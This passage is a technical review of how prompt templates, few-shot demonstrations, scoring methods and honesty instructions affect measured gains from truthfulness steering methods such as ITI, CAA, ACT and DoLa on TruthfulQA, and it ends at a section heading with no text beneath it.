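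The leaderboard listed TruthfulQA as a 0-shot test. Clémentine, a contributor to its code, later added a note that the Harness puts six examples before every TruthfulQA question, even when the user sets the number of examples to zero. Lin and colleagues also use "zero-shot" this way, but readers who see "0-shot" in a results table will probably assume that the model saw only the question.

Other suites do different things under the same benchmark name:

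- EvalScope's *truthful qa* page lists the test as 0-shot, but its sample prompt asks for a single letter and then begins with the first trivia question from the QA prompt.
- Aleph Alpha's *Source code for eval_framework.tasks.benchmarks.truthfulqa* treats the default pairs as ordinary few-shot examples and includes only as many as the user requests, so zero really means none.
- The UK government's version of Lin and colleagues' benchmark asks for a lettered answer in a fixed format.
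- *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* set aside a fifth of TruthfulQA, drew five examples from it for each prompt, and tested on the rest. Lin and colleagues had advised against this.

A steered score from the Harness and a baseline from code that shows only the question can therefore both be called zero-shot, even though the steered model's prompt also includes six demonstrations. Removing those demonstrations changed GPT-3's share of true written answers by 8.5 points, which is as large as some published steering gains. To tell whether a published zero-shot gain applies to questions shown without demonstrations, a reader has to know which suite the team used, and often which version.

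### Templates in *Mind Your Format*

The prompts in Lin and colleagues' table differ in content, but changes that leave the content alone can also matter. *Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) cites two earlier findings. Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that minor formatting changes made a significant difference even to large models, and Mizrahi and colleagues (2023) found that very similar instructions could produce drastically different scores in models trained to follow instructions.

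Voronov and colleagues wanted to know what this does to comparisons between methods. They tested 21 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on four classification datasets: the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), the topics of encyclopedia entries (DBPedia), the topics of news stories (AG News) and the types of answer that questions call for (TREC). Each template had four parts:

- the words around the input, such as "text:" or "sentence:"
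- the words around the label, such as "sentiment:" or "It was"
- the separator between an input and its label
- the separator between one demonstration and the next

Combining the options for each part gives 216 templates for SST-2 and 168 for each of the other datasets, none of which looks like an obvious mistake.

Voronov and colleagues drew three random sets of demonstrations for each model and dataset and ran each set with ten random templates. Even for the largest models, the standard deviation of the 30 accuracies was as much as 35% of their mean. Llama 2 70B averaged 83% on SST-2 with two demonstrations, and the standard deviation was 14 points. With the worst templates, strong models did no better than random guessing.

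Not all of this spread comes from the templates, because the 30 runs also differ in their demonstrations. Falcon 40B had a standard deviation of 5 points on SST-2 across ten templates with no demonstrations, and 17 points across the 30 runs with two demonstrations. Some of the increase may come from the choice of demonstrations, and some from the template, which now formats two worked examples as well as the test item.

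Voronov and colleagues then compared the ordinary method of few-shot classification, "direct", with two methods meant to improve on it. Direct picks the label to which the model assigns the highest probability after the input. "Calibration" first corrects for the model's bias toward certain labels, measured by giving it a meaningless placeholder as input. "Channel" picks the label that makes the input most probable. Both alternatives generally beat direct, but the ranges of scores overlapped substantially for a number of models and datasets. A good template for direct could therefore raise scores as much as switching to a better method. The papers that introduced channel and calibration had no template in common, so the channel paper's better results than calibration may have been due to its choice of templates.

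The evidence that published gains depended on lucky templates is more mixed. Voronov and colleagues reran two methods for choosing demonstrations, first with the template from the original paper and then with ten random ones. With one method, z-ICL, GPT-J's accuracy on SST-2 dropped from 86% to 61%. But across all 12 combinations of method, model and dataset in their tables, the average fell in four cases and rose in eight. A score from a single template can therefore be too high or too low, which makes it a poor estimate of what the method usually achieves.

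The best templates for one model are often not the best for another, so using a single good template everywhere may not solve this problem. Voronov and colleagues ranked 30 templates for each model, with the demonstrations held fixed, and compared the top tens. They scored each pair of lists by dividing the number of templates that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Two lists that share k templates score k/(20 − k), so a score above 0.5 requires at least seven in common. Lists drawn at random would share about three and score about 0.2. Only a few pairs of models scored above 0.5, and overlap was often low even between models from the same family.

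The best templates also varied with the prediction method. The average overlap in best templates between pairs of the three methods ranged from 0.23 to 0.54 depending on the dataset, and the lowest value was hardly better than chance. Adding more demonstrations also changed the ranking. Voronov and colleagues could not build a good template by combining good parts either. For Falcon 40B on SST-2, "sentiment:" was one of the worst ways to introduce the label on average, yet the best template contained it.

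These experiments compared ways of prompting a model and reading off its answer, without steering, fine-tuning for honesty or testing truthfulness. The same reasoning applies to any comparison of two methods under one template. If the best template for direct prediction is often a mediocre one for the channel method, the best template for a plain model may be a mediocre one for the same model with steering. Using the same template in both conditions removes the confound, but the choice of template can still favour one condition. Developers usually tune the layer and strength of steering under a single template, which could favour the steered model if the plain model would have done better under another. Voronov and colleagues recommend either averaging over several templates or giving each method its own best one. Experiments with steering are needed to measure how much the gain from it varies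 across templates.

### Rigid scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of the option letters immediately after the prompt. If a template leads the model to begin with "The correct option is", all the letters are improbable at that point, and the most probable one may not match the answer the model is about to write. Similarly, tests of written answers can miss a correct paraphrase when they search for an exact string.

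Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks under 12 templates. Where possible, they scored each run both by the usual rigid method and by asking another language model to judge whether the response matched the reference answer. The largest contrast was for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its accuracy ranged from 25% (chance level with four options) to 90% when scored by letter probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When scored by the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Judge scoring also made model rankings more consistent across templates, raising the average correlation between rankings of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

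A judge wasn't necessary on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the rule-based scorer recognises equivalent mathematical expressions and its rankings were already as stable as the judge's. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using a judge raised the correlation between rankings of the same four models only from 0.15 to 0.50, so some instability remained.

Individual answers also changed more than the averages show. Human annotators checked the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, and for GPQA Diamond the figure was 48%. The average can stay the same because some answers become correct as others become wrong. An intervention that corrects ten answers in a hundred under one template could therefore correct a partly different ten under another,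 even if the average gain is the same.

This argument weakens the evidence from *Mind Your Format*, which scored models by the probabilities of labels. The problem remains for honesty research, because TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores also depend on probabilities. If those probabilities change with the template while the model's written answers do not, the published score still changes. Rigid scoring could even make an intervention appear to improve honesty when it doesn't. For example, fine-tuning that only taught a model to begin its answer with a letter would raise its score on a test scored only on the first token.

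Hua and colleagues' templates change the wording and layout of the request but don't urge the model to be honest. Lin and colleagues' helpful prompt changes what the model is supposed to do, so its large effect is compatible with Hua and colleagues' results. The newest models Hua and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from early 2025, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

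Casademunt and colleagues tested honesty directly in the Chinese model Qwen3-32B. They had the model answer all 817 TruthfulQA questions, used a second model to discard untruthful or incorrect answers, and kept 533. They then put random selections of these in front of questions on politically sensitive topics. The model's answers became significantly more honest, with no change to its weights or activations. The researchers expected more examples to help further, but honesty began to drop at 32, so they settled on 16. They also found that most of the benefit came from filling the context, whatever the text contained. If that holds for other models, an improvement after adding truthful examples does not by itself show that the model learned truthfulness from them. A fair test would compare the examples with unrelated text of the same length.

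### Sensitivity in the judge

Replacing rigid scoring with a language model adds a second prompt, the judge's instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two equivalent wordings, one beginning "You are an impartial judge" and the other asking for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and giving step-by-step instructions. The judge chose the better of two responses 20 times for each question. GPT-4o-mini's majority choice was the same under both wordings on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's was the same on seven of ten.

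Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate. Choosing between two responses is also probably harder than checking one against a reference answer, which is what Hua and colleagues had their judge do. They found almost identical results when they replaced their Gemini judge with GPT-4o-mini. The more a truthfulness score relies on the judge's own assessment, the more the wording of the judge's prompt is likely to matter.

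The evaluation prompt can also affect a judge indirectly, by changing the kind of answer it assesses. The automated judge that Lin and colleagues trained agreed with human judgements on 96% of GPT-3-175B's answers under the QA prompt but on only 80% under the long-form prompt. It had seen few long answers in training and often misjudged them. It rated 40.5% of the answers under the long-form prompt as true, whereas humans rated 35.7% as true. An intervention that makes answers longer could introduce the same kind of error, which would then be counted as part of the measured gain or loss.

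### An explanation from hidden states

Scoring can't explain all of the sensitivity, because the probabilities inside the model do change with the wording. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain why. They compare the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, where a hidden state is the vector of activations at a given layer. Call these vectors h₀ and h₁, and let π(y | h) be the probability that the model assigns to the next token y. If h₀ and h₁ are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

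ln π(y | h₁) − ln π(y | h₀) ≈ g₀ · (h₁ − h₀)

where g₀ is the gradient at h₀, which measures how fast the log-probability changes as each activation changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so approximately

|ln π(y | h₁) − ln π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If a model brought the two hidden states close together, the right-hand side would be small and the two wordings would have to give similar probabilities. Liu and Chu found that an image classifier draws pictures of the same class together in a similar way over much of its depth, but that language models move equivalent prompts apart. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of two equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. The bound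 rose in all 11 models they tested, the largest of which had 4 billion parameters. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also tended to have larger differences in correctness between templates.

A high bound allows a large difference in probability but doesn't require one. If the change in the hidden state is at right angles to the gradient, the first-order effect is zero, however far apart the two states are. The approximation is also least reliable when the distance is large, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that it introduces some error. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why the answers may differ than for predicting by how much.

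Liu and Chu also found that typing errors in a prompt usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by slips in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. They suggest this is because a misspelling changes how the model divides a word into tokens, whereas a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact.

In another analysis, they compared how much of the variation in the logit of the next token (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) came from the template and how much came from the question. The template accounted for more in nine of the 11 models. This may matter less than it seems, because a template that ends with a request for A, B, C or D can raise the logits of all four letters equally, which would leave the model's choice among them unchanged.

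In the most direct test, Liu and Chu ran the model on one wording, replaced the hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from the other wording, and let the remaining layers run as normal. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in log-probability between the two wordings was 2.49 before the replacement, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. This supports the claim that differences in hidden states cause the differences in output, although using the other prompt's hidden state was almost certain to bring the outputs somewhat closer.

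Liu and Chu call this activation steering, but it has a different purpose from the steering in ITI or CAA. It makes the model respond to one wording as it would to another, so if the second wording leads to a false answer, the first will tend to as well. Honesty steering adds the same vector v to the activations whatever the wording, so the distance between the two hidden states at that layer doesn't change: (h₁ + v) − (h₀ + v) = h₁ − h₀. This account gives no reason to expect an honesty vector to make a model less sensitive to its prompt.

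The same approximation shows how steering and wording could interact. To first order, adding v changes the log-probability of y by g₀ · v under the first wording and by g₁ · v under the second, where g₁ is the gradient at h₁. The interaction on this scale is the difference, (g₁ − g₀) · v. Steering can therefore change the log-probability equally under two wordings that start from very different probabilities, as long as g₀ · v and g₁ · v are equal. Liu and Chu's bound uses the gradient at only one of the two wordings, so it can't predict whether an honesty vector will work better under one than the other.

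## Few-shot demonstrations and steering

*Inference-Time Intervention* reports TruthfulQA scores for LLaMA-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, under four conditions: with steering, with demonstrations taken from the benchmark, with both, and with neither. The steering directions and the demonstrations each came from 5% of the questions, or about 41. The first four columns of scores are published averages over three runs, and the last two are differences calculated from them.

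| Score (%) | Neither | ITI | Demonstrations | Both | Gain from ITI without demonstrations | Gain from ITI with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True × informative | 30.5 | 43.5 | 49.5 | 51.4 | 13.0 | 1.9 |
| True | 31.6 | 49.1 | 49.5 | 53.5 | 17.5 | 4.0 |
| Multiple choice (MC1) | 25.7 | 25.9 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Steering raises the true × informative score by 13.0 points without demonstrations but by only 1.9 points with them, an interaction of −11.1 points. Demonstrations raise the score by 19.0 points without steering and 7.9 points with it. A ceiling effect doesn't explain the interaction, because all four scores lie between 30% and 52%, and steering's effect also shrinks in log-odds, from 0.56 without demonstrations to 0.08 with them. Nor is the interaction an artifact of multiplying the truth rate by the informativeness rate, because it also appears in the truth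 rate alone, where steering adds 0.74 to the log-odds without demonstrations and 0.16 with them.

The multiple-choice row says little about interaction because steering did almost nothing there to begin with. Demonstrations added 6.8 points.

### Prompts and run-to-run variation

All four conditions in this table, including the "baseline", used ITI's usual prompt, which contains an instruction and six trivia answers. Li and colleagues put the TruthfulQA demonstrations between that prompt and the test question, so the table shows the effect of adding about 40 demonstrations from the benchmark to the six already there. The exact number is unclear because the table's caption gives 5% of TruthfulQA, but the appendix gives 10% for the demonstrations. If the appendix is right, the prompt drew on twice as many questions as the steering directions did.

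The paper reports no standard deviations for these four conditions. Its appendix reports some for a different experiment, in which ITI used half of the benchmark. The true × informative score there had a standard deviation of 0.0495 over five runs. The column heading has a per cent sign, but the number must be a fraction, meaning about 5 points. If the row were in percentages, the multiple-choice standard deviation would be 0.004 points, which is less than a single changed answer among 817 questions in one run would produce.

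If the three conditions other than the baseline each varied independently by 5 points from run to run, the interaction would, at a rough guess, have a standard error of about 5 points. The measured interaction of −11.1 is a little over twice that. Scores with demonstrations may vary more, because they depend on which questions the researchers drew, but some of that error may cancel if the two conditions with demonstrations used the same draw. The table is decent evidence of substitution, but it doesn't show whether steering adds 2 points, 8 points or nothing when demonstrations are already in the prompt.

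The paper calls the choice of prompting strategy "orthogonal" to ITI. This is correct in that a developer can use both at once, and doing so gave the best score. But the paper's table shows that ITI does not add its 13 points on top of whatever a good prompt achieves, so the word could easily mislead a reader.

### Two later tests on the same model

Two other teams repeated the experiment on LLaMA-7B while introducing their own steering methods. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, used 40 questions for training. OpenAI had retired the usual judge models by then, so they trained replacements, and their scores are lower throughout. Their method, ACT, clusters questions by how the model's activations differ between true and false answers, and derives separate steering vectors for each cluster. ACT also varies the steering strength, multiplying each vector by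 α(1 − p + β) instead of the fixed α used in ITI, where p is a probe's estimate of how truthful the current activation already is and β is a constant.

*Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces TrFr, a method that finds several perpendicular directions for each attention head and combines them. The method also cuts the training answers off at random points, so that the probes learn from partial answers as well as complete ones.

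The true × informative scores are:

| Test | Neither | Steering | Demonstrations | Both | Gain without demonstrations | Gain with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, original | 30.5 | 43.5 | 49.5 | 51.4 | 13.0 | 1.9 |
| ITI, Wang and colleagues | 23.0 | 28.6 | 39.5 | 39.4 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| ITI, Chen and colleagues | 32.4 | 40.2 | 45.9 | 48.2 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| ACT | 23.0 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 46.6 | 16.1 | 7.1 |
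| TrFr | 32.4 | 41.5 | 45.9 | 57.5 | 9.1 | 11.6 |

ITI loses most of its gain in all three tests. ACT keeps a little under half of its gain. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that they "confirmed the orthogonality" of ACT and few-shot prompting, because ACT improved the few-shot score by 18%. By the same measure, ACT improved the score without TruthfulQA demonstrations by 70%.

TrFr is the exception, because its gain grew slightly, but this result may rest on very few answers. In the few-shot part of Chen and colleagues' table, every truth and multiple-choice score from their own runs is a multiple of 1/120 after rounding, which suggests that the scores summarise 120 answers. If so, TrFr raised the number of true answers from 40 to 55 without demonstrations and from 57 to 75 with them. These gains of 15 and 18 differ by only three answers, which is weak evidence of synergy rather than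 perfect additivity. The evidence that ITI's gain shrank in the same test, from 14 answers to 8, isn't much stronger. ITI's gain changed in the same direction in all three papers, but they share a model and a benchmark, and the two later ones share some authors.

According to Wang and colleagues, steering works poorly in LLaMA models above 7 billion parameters because these more often reply that they have no comment, and demonstrations reduce this problem. With demonstrations in the prompt, ACT raised the truth rate by 11 to 16 points at all four sizes they tested. The gains in true × informative were much less even: 7.1 points at 7 billion parameters, 2.6 at 13 billion, 6.8 at 33 billion and 1.6 at 65 billion. If steering does fail in the larger models without demonstrations, steering and demonstrations would be synergistic there. The comparison across sizes can't confirm this because all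 of its prompts included demonstrations.

### Why the gains overlap

One possible reason is that steering and demonstrations use the same 40 labelled questions. These contain limited information about what TruthfulQA rewards, and a vector built from them can't add what the model has already learned by reading them in the prompt. But ITI seems to need little of this information. Li and colleagues found that truthfulness levelled off early as they added training questions, and ITI scored no higher with half the benchmark (42.3) than with 5% of it (43.5), although the two experiments differ in other ways. A direction that can be found from 40 questions is probably not specific to them. Building the vector and the demonstrations from different questions would test whether the overlap matters.

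Both methods may also teach the same style of answer. Many true answers in TruthfulQA deny the premise of the question, and the sample answers in ITI's appendix show steering pushing the model toward such denials. When asked what happens if you walk under a ladder, LLaMA answered "You will have bad luck", but the steered model answered that nothing happens. Steering also changed the answer about which blood type makes the best CEOs from "type O" to "no correlation". Forty worked examples with many similar denials would teach the same style, so steering would add less if the prompt already included them.

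The multiple-choice scores are some evidence against this explanation. If both methods made denials more probable, both should also make the true options more probable, but demonstrations added 6.8 points and steering added 0.2. Steering can have a larger effect on this track. With half the benchmark used for training and a higher strength, ITI raised the same score from 25.7% to 28.8%.

The steering strength is a third possible explanation. Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and α = 15 from a sweep without TruthfulQA demonstrations, where true × informative first rose with the strength and then fell because a strongly steered model declines to answer too often. If demonstrations have already moved the model part of the way, the same strength could take it past the peak. Wang and colleagues' replication of ITI is consistent with this. With demonstrations in the prompt, steering raised the truth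 rate from 43.2% to 49.2%, but informativeness fell from about 91% to 80% (calculated by dividing the published scores), and the product didn't change. Weaker steering might have kept some of the gain.

Excessive steering strength is a less convincing explanation for the smaller gain in the truth rate. Too much steering should reduce informativeness before it reduces truthfulness, but in the original table the gain in truth also shrank, from 17.5 points to 4.0. Retuning α with the demonstrations in the prompt would probably recover some of the lost benefit, but not all of it.

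If demonstrations raise p, the probe's truthfulness score for the activations, ACT steers less strongly, so the demonstrations partly replace the steering. That may be why ACT combines better with demonstrations than ITI does, since it is less likely to steer too strongly.

Finally, a direction found without demonstrations may not be the right one after the model has read 40 of them. In their persona experiments, Bigelow and colleagues recomputed the steering vector after different numbers of demonstrations. A single added example made its direction much less similar to the original. But the recomputed vectors, scaled to the original length, had a weaker effect than the original, so recomputing the direction doesn't necessarily improve it. Their main model, in which steering and demonstrations add in log-odds, doesn't fit ITI's table, where the log-odds gain falls by more than four-fifths.

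Answer style seems the most likely explanation for most of the overlap, with the untuned strength adding to it. This is a judgement about plausibility, because none of the three papers varied the training questions, the answer style or the strength separately.

### Gemini 1.5

The LLaMA experiments used a weak model that learned a lot from demonstrations. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja described what happened at Google DeepMind when a model's ability to learn from demonstrations changed partway through a project. Turner had also written *Gaming TruthfulQA*, under the name TurnTrout.

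Turner and Kurzeja trained a steering vector with a method called BiDPO, which starts with an arbitrary vector and adjusts it by gradient descent, whereas CAA averages recorded activations. Adding the trained vector should make the correct answer more probable and the incorrect one less so, and subtracting it should do the reverse. The model's weights stay fixed. They used 256 multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions for training, 256 for validation and 304 for testing. They compared the vector with a prompt containing all 256 training questions as demonstrations and with a rank-1 LoRA trained on the same questions.

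| Condition | Gemini 1.5 Flash, version 1 | Gemini 1.5, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | about 75% | 75% |
| Steering vector | up 16 points | 92.6% |
| 256 demonstrations | 78.8%, up from 74.6% | 95% |
| LoRA | up 17.8 points | at least 95% |
| LoRA and vector | 93.3% | no gain from combining them |

On version 1, steering beat demonstrations by about 12 points. Some vectors gained about 11 points on TruthfulQA with little loss on general multiple-choice tests. One training step on a single question produced a gain of 10.5 points. When the model wrote free-form answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the steered version better 56.6% of the time, a small but statistically significant advantage. A client team inside Google strongly preferred steered models to models with a system prompt.

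Nearly all of these results reversed with version 2. The vector no longer outperformed 256 demonstrations, and training on a single question no longer produced a significant gain. Steering made free-form answers slightly worse, which Turner and Kurzeja checked by rating pairs of answers blind. The client team received a new vector for the new model but now strongly preferred the system prompt.

Yet the vector's own gain on multiple choice rose only slightly, from 16 points on version 1 to 17.6 on version 2, so a report that compared the steered model only with the plain one would have shown slight progress. The gain from demonstrations rose much more, from about 4 points to 20. Turner and Kurzeja concluded that version 1 had been unusually poor at learning from examples in its prompt. Steering had looked strong partly because the prompted baseline was weak, even though the prompt contained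 every question in the training set.

The ranking on version 2 is less certain than the reversal, because 92.6% and 95% differ by only six or seven questions in a set of this size. The vector and the demonstrations were roughly tied. A vector also adds almost no compute when the model runs, while 256 demonstrations make every prompt much longer. That is a practical reason to prefer steering even when the scores are equal, though a weaker one if the free-form answers get worse.

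Turner and Kurzeja later found that a labelling error in version 1 had reversed the correct answer to every question in part of HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers. The vector had appeared to raise accuracy on these questions from 25% to 56%, which looked like evidence that truthfulness training carried over to other tests. If each question had two possible answers, accuracy had actually fallen from 75% to 44%. Turner and Kurzeja also came to doubt TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, because a vector might learn superficial patterns in the options.

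Turner called the outcome "largely negative" in a forum post and said that Ryan Greenblatt, who had been sceptical, predicted it better than Turner did.

The study compares steering with demonstrations but reports no score for the two together, so we can't tell whether they substitute for each other in Gemini. It does report a score for the vector combined with LoRA. On version 1, the vector added 16 points alone but only about 1 point on top of LoRA, less than the standard error of 1.7 points. In log-odds, the vector's gain fell from about 1.2 to 0.1. Even if wrong reference answers capped the attainable score at 95%, rescaling to that maximum would still give a fall from about 1.7 to 0.4. The gains from the vector and LoRA, which were trained on the same questions, overlapped much as those from ITI and its demonstrations did.

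### Re-testing steering with fixed demonstrations

Many studies of truthfulness steering keep the same demonstrations in every condition. For example, *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) compares an improved version of ITI with the original and with the unsteered model, all under few-shot prompting. *IDEEA* (2026), whose method chooses steering directions according to the input, puts every question inside a prompt with six demonstrations. Each study therefore measures the effect of steering under only one prompting condition, but estimating an interaction between steering and demonstrations requires measuring that effect under two.

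*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), the largest re-test of steering, has the same limitation in its section on truthfulness. It examined three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Only DoLa aims at factual accuracy, and the paper tested it on 10 of the models.

DoLa adds no vector. At each step it works out which token the model would favour if it stopped at an earlier layer, and picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. It then scores each sufficiently probable token x by

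ln[q_final(x) / q_early(x)]

and converts these scores into probabilities. The idea is that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so the tokens that gain most between the two layers should be the factual ones.

Da Silva and colleagues tested 10 models on TruthfulQA with and without DoLa, putting the same six demonstrations before every question. Each demonstration was a question with one correct answer. They picked the settings that gave each model its highest MC1 score, which favours DoLa. MC1 still rose in only two models, from 26% to 32% in LLaMA-7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia-6.9B. It stayed the same in five and fell in three, most in Qwen 2 72B (from 44% to 39%).

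They also found an error in the original calculation, which had treated DoLa's scores as log-probabilities without converting them first. This can raise or lower an answer's score because of its length. Correcting it reduced LLaMA-7B's score on MC2, the share of probability on true answers, from 64% to 52%, against a baseline of 41%. To see why DoLa fails elsewhere, they examined how answers emerge across the layers of several models. They found that correct and incorrect tokens became probable at the same late layer, so subtracting an earlier layer's scores does little to distinguish them.

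The re-test used the same demonstrations throughout, so it can't show whether DoLa would help these models on bare questions. But it is a reason to be careful with the LLaMA-7B results for ITI. That model, from early 2023, responded to DoLa more than almost any other in the test, and it could also be unusually responsive to other interventions.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, try to replace demonstrations rather than improve on them. To build a function vector, researchers run the model on many prompts with 10 demonstrations each and average the output of each of the attention heads that matter most for the task. They then add the sum of these averages to the activations for a prompt with no demonstrations. Task vectors are simpler. Researchers record the activations at one layer after five demonstrations and use them to overwrite the activations at the same layer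 in the new prompt. If either method worked perfectly, the model would behave as though the demonstrations were in the prompt.

Da Silva and colleagues tested this on 11 simple tasks, such as naming antonyms, giving the capital of a country and translating single words. They compared accuracy with the vector and no demonstrations against accuracy with five demonstrations and no vector. The table shows the share of model-task combinations that reached each fraction of the five-demonstration score.

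| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

So a vector made from demonstrations often reproduces part of their effect and less often nearly all of it. None of these tasks measures honesty, and the study never combines a vector with demonstrations. Still, the part that vectors fail to reproduce is a reason to expect demonstrations to add something to steering, even when their effects overlap heavily. In ITI's table, adding demonstrations to the steered model still gained 7.9 points, which is consistent with this.

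### Comparisons from 2026

Recent studies of truthfulness mostly treat demonstrations as an alternative to steering. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses three or eight demonstrations in which the model answers correctly whether the user's stated opinion is right or wrong. Among the baselines, this prompting raised honesty the most, by 11.7 points on average, and lowered sycophancy the most, by 13.4. CAA produced larger shifts in the undesirable directions, lowering honesty and raising sycophancy. CAA would therefore look better in a comparison that counts shifts in both directions than in one that counts only improvements.

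In the censored Chinese models that Casademunt and colleagues studied, few-shot prompting was also among the most reliable methods, along with fine-tuning and sampling without the chat template, but steering was not. The 16 TruthfulQA demonstrations also worked in much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, on which the researchers didn't try steering because of the models' size.

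Demonstrations don't always help, however. *TRACESTEER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two diffusion language models, which fill in many masked tokens at once over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA-8B-Instruct, demonstrations raised MC1 from 22.1% to 30.3% but lowered true × informative from 40.3% to 35.8%. Dream-7B-Instruct also gained on MC1 but lost on true × informative, mainly because its written answers became less informative. CAA raised each score by less than 2 points in LLaDA, so demonstrations look much better than CAA on multiple choice but worse on written answers. The scores are consistent with a test set of 122 questions, so the drop in LLaDA's truth rate from 49.2% to 45.1% would amount to five answers.

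*Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) does test steering both with and without demonstrations, but on a different task, writing more natural training text in languages with little data. Steering often improved F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by 10 points or more without demonstrations, but the same settings gave smaller gains with them. The paper calls this "a clear saturation effect" and attributes it to the examples having already moved the model toward human-like text. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 2 27B, which seemed to benefit from both. This resembles Wang and colleagues' report that larger LLaMA models need demonstrations for steering to work well. These two loosely related results don't establish a trend, but they make it risky to assume that the near-total substitution in LLaMA-7B also holds for much larger models.

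## Honesty instructions and system prompts

An honesty instruction, usually placed in the system prompt, names the quality that a model would otherwise have to infer from demonstrations. It takes a sentence or two instead of 40 worked examples, but it works only if training has taught the model to follow instructions. An instruction like "Be truthful" also doesn't specify whether to guess or abstain when unsure, or how long an answer should be, while demonstrations show both. Other text in the prompt can contradict the instruction, for instance by giving the model a role in which it has something to hide.

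Studies disagree about whether demonstrations or system prompts work better. In early experiments, Panickssery and colleagues found demonstrations less effective than system prompts, so they compared contrastive activation addition (CAA) with system prompts. Casademunt and colleagues found that demonstrations were among the most reliable methods for censored Chinese models, while the honesty system prompt was not. The best wording for the system prompt also depended on the model. For Qwen3-32B, it was an order to be completely honest and never withhold facts. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model from the same family, it was a statement that the model is a neutral encyclopedia.

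### Steering vectors made from instructions

An instruction and a steering vector may act through the same internal direction, because researchers often build honesty vectors out of instructions. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, gave Llama 2 chat models the same texts under two instructions, "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and recorded the differences in activations. The texts came from a general instruction-following dataset, so that nothing from TruthfulQA would leak into the vector. Zou and colleagues used the differences in three ways:

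- For a reading vector, they found one direction that summarises the differences across many texts, and added it to the activations for every question.
- For a contrast vector, they ran each test question under both instructions and added the difference for that question. This takes over three times as much computation.
- For LoRRA, they trained a LoRA correction until the model's activations, with neither instruction present, resembled what adding the contrast vector would produce.

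All three raised accuracy on TruthfulQA's MC1 score:

| Intervention | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

A vector made from instructions raised the model's accuracy on this test, but Zou and colleagues report that prompting the model to be more truthful did not.

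Strength is one possible reason. Let h₊ be the model's average activation under the truthful instruction, h₋ its average under the untruthful one, and h₀ its average with neither. The steering vector is v = h₊ − h₋. Suppose h₀ lies on the line between the other two, a fraction f of the way from h₋ to h₊. Adding the truthful instruction then moves the activations by

h₊ − h₀ = (1 − f)v

If the plain model is already most of the way to the truthful end, say at f = 0.8, the instruction has the same effect as steering at a strength of 0.2, and adding v at full strength moves the activations five times as far. This is a large simplification, because h₀ need not lie on the line and the instruction stays in the prompt, where every later token can attend to it.

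An honesty instruction and steering that share a direction are substitutes only if they have diminishing returns along it. With the instruction and steering at strength m, the activations become h₀ + (1 − f + m)v. If the log-odds of a true answer rise linearly along v, as in Bigelow and colleagues' model, the two effects still add. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found something like diminishing returns in Llama 3.1 8B, where the expression of a trait peaked at low to moderate steering strengths and then declined. An honesty instruction could produce part of the rise before steering begins, leaving less for steering to add.

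Zou and colleagues' negative result also applies only to prompts that ask for truthful answers. Another of their prompts showed the model each candidate answer and asked it to rate how truthful the answer was, using a scale of seven verbal ratings. Picking the highest-rated answer raised the 13B model's accuracy from 35.9% to 50.3%, better than LoRRA and slightly worse than the contrast vector. The 7B model gained only about one percentage point. A prompted baseline that asks the model to judge answers can therefore be much stronger than one that asks it to be honest.

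Casademunt and colleagues used a similar contrast for one of their steering vectors. They paired an instruction to give accurate information with one to give false information, and followed both with the same true sentence about the blue whale. Because the replies are identical, the vector can only capture the instructions' effect on the activations. CAA's vectors come from the letters of multiple-choice answers, so there is less reason to expect them to overlap with an instruction's effect.

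### CAA with and without a system prompt

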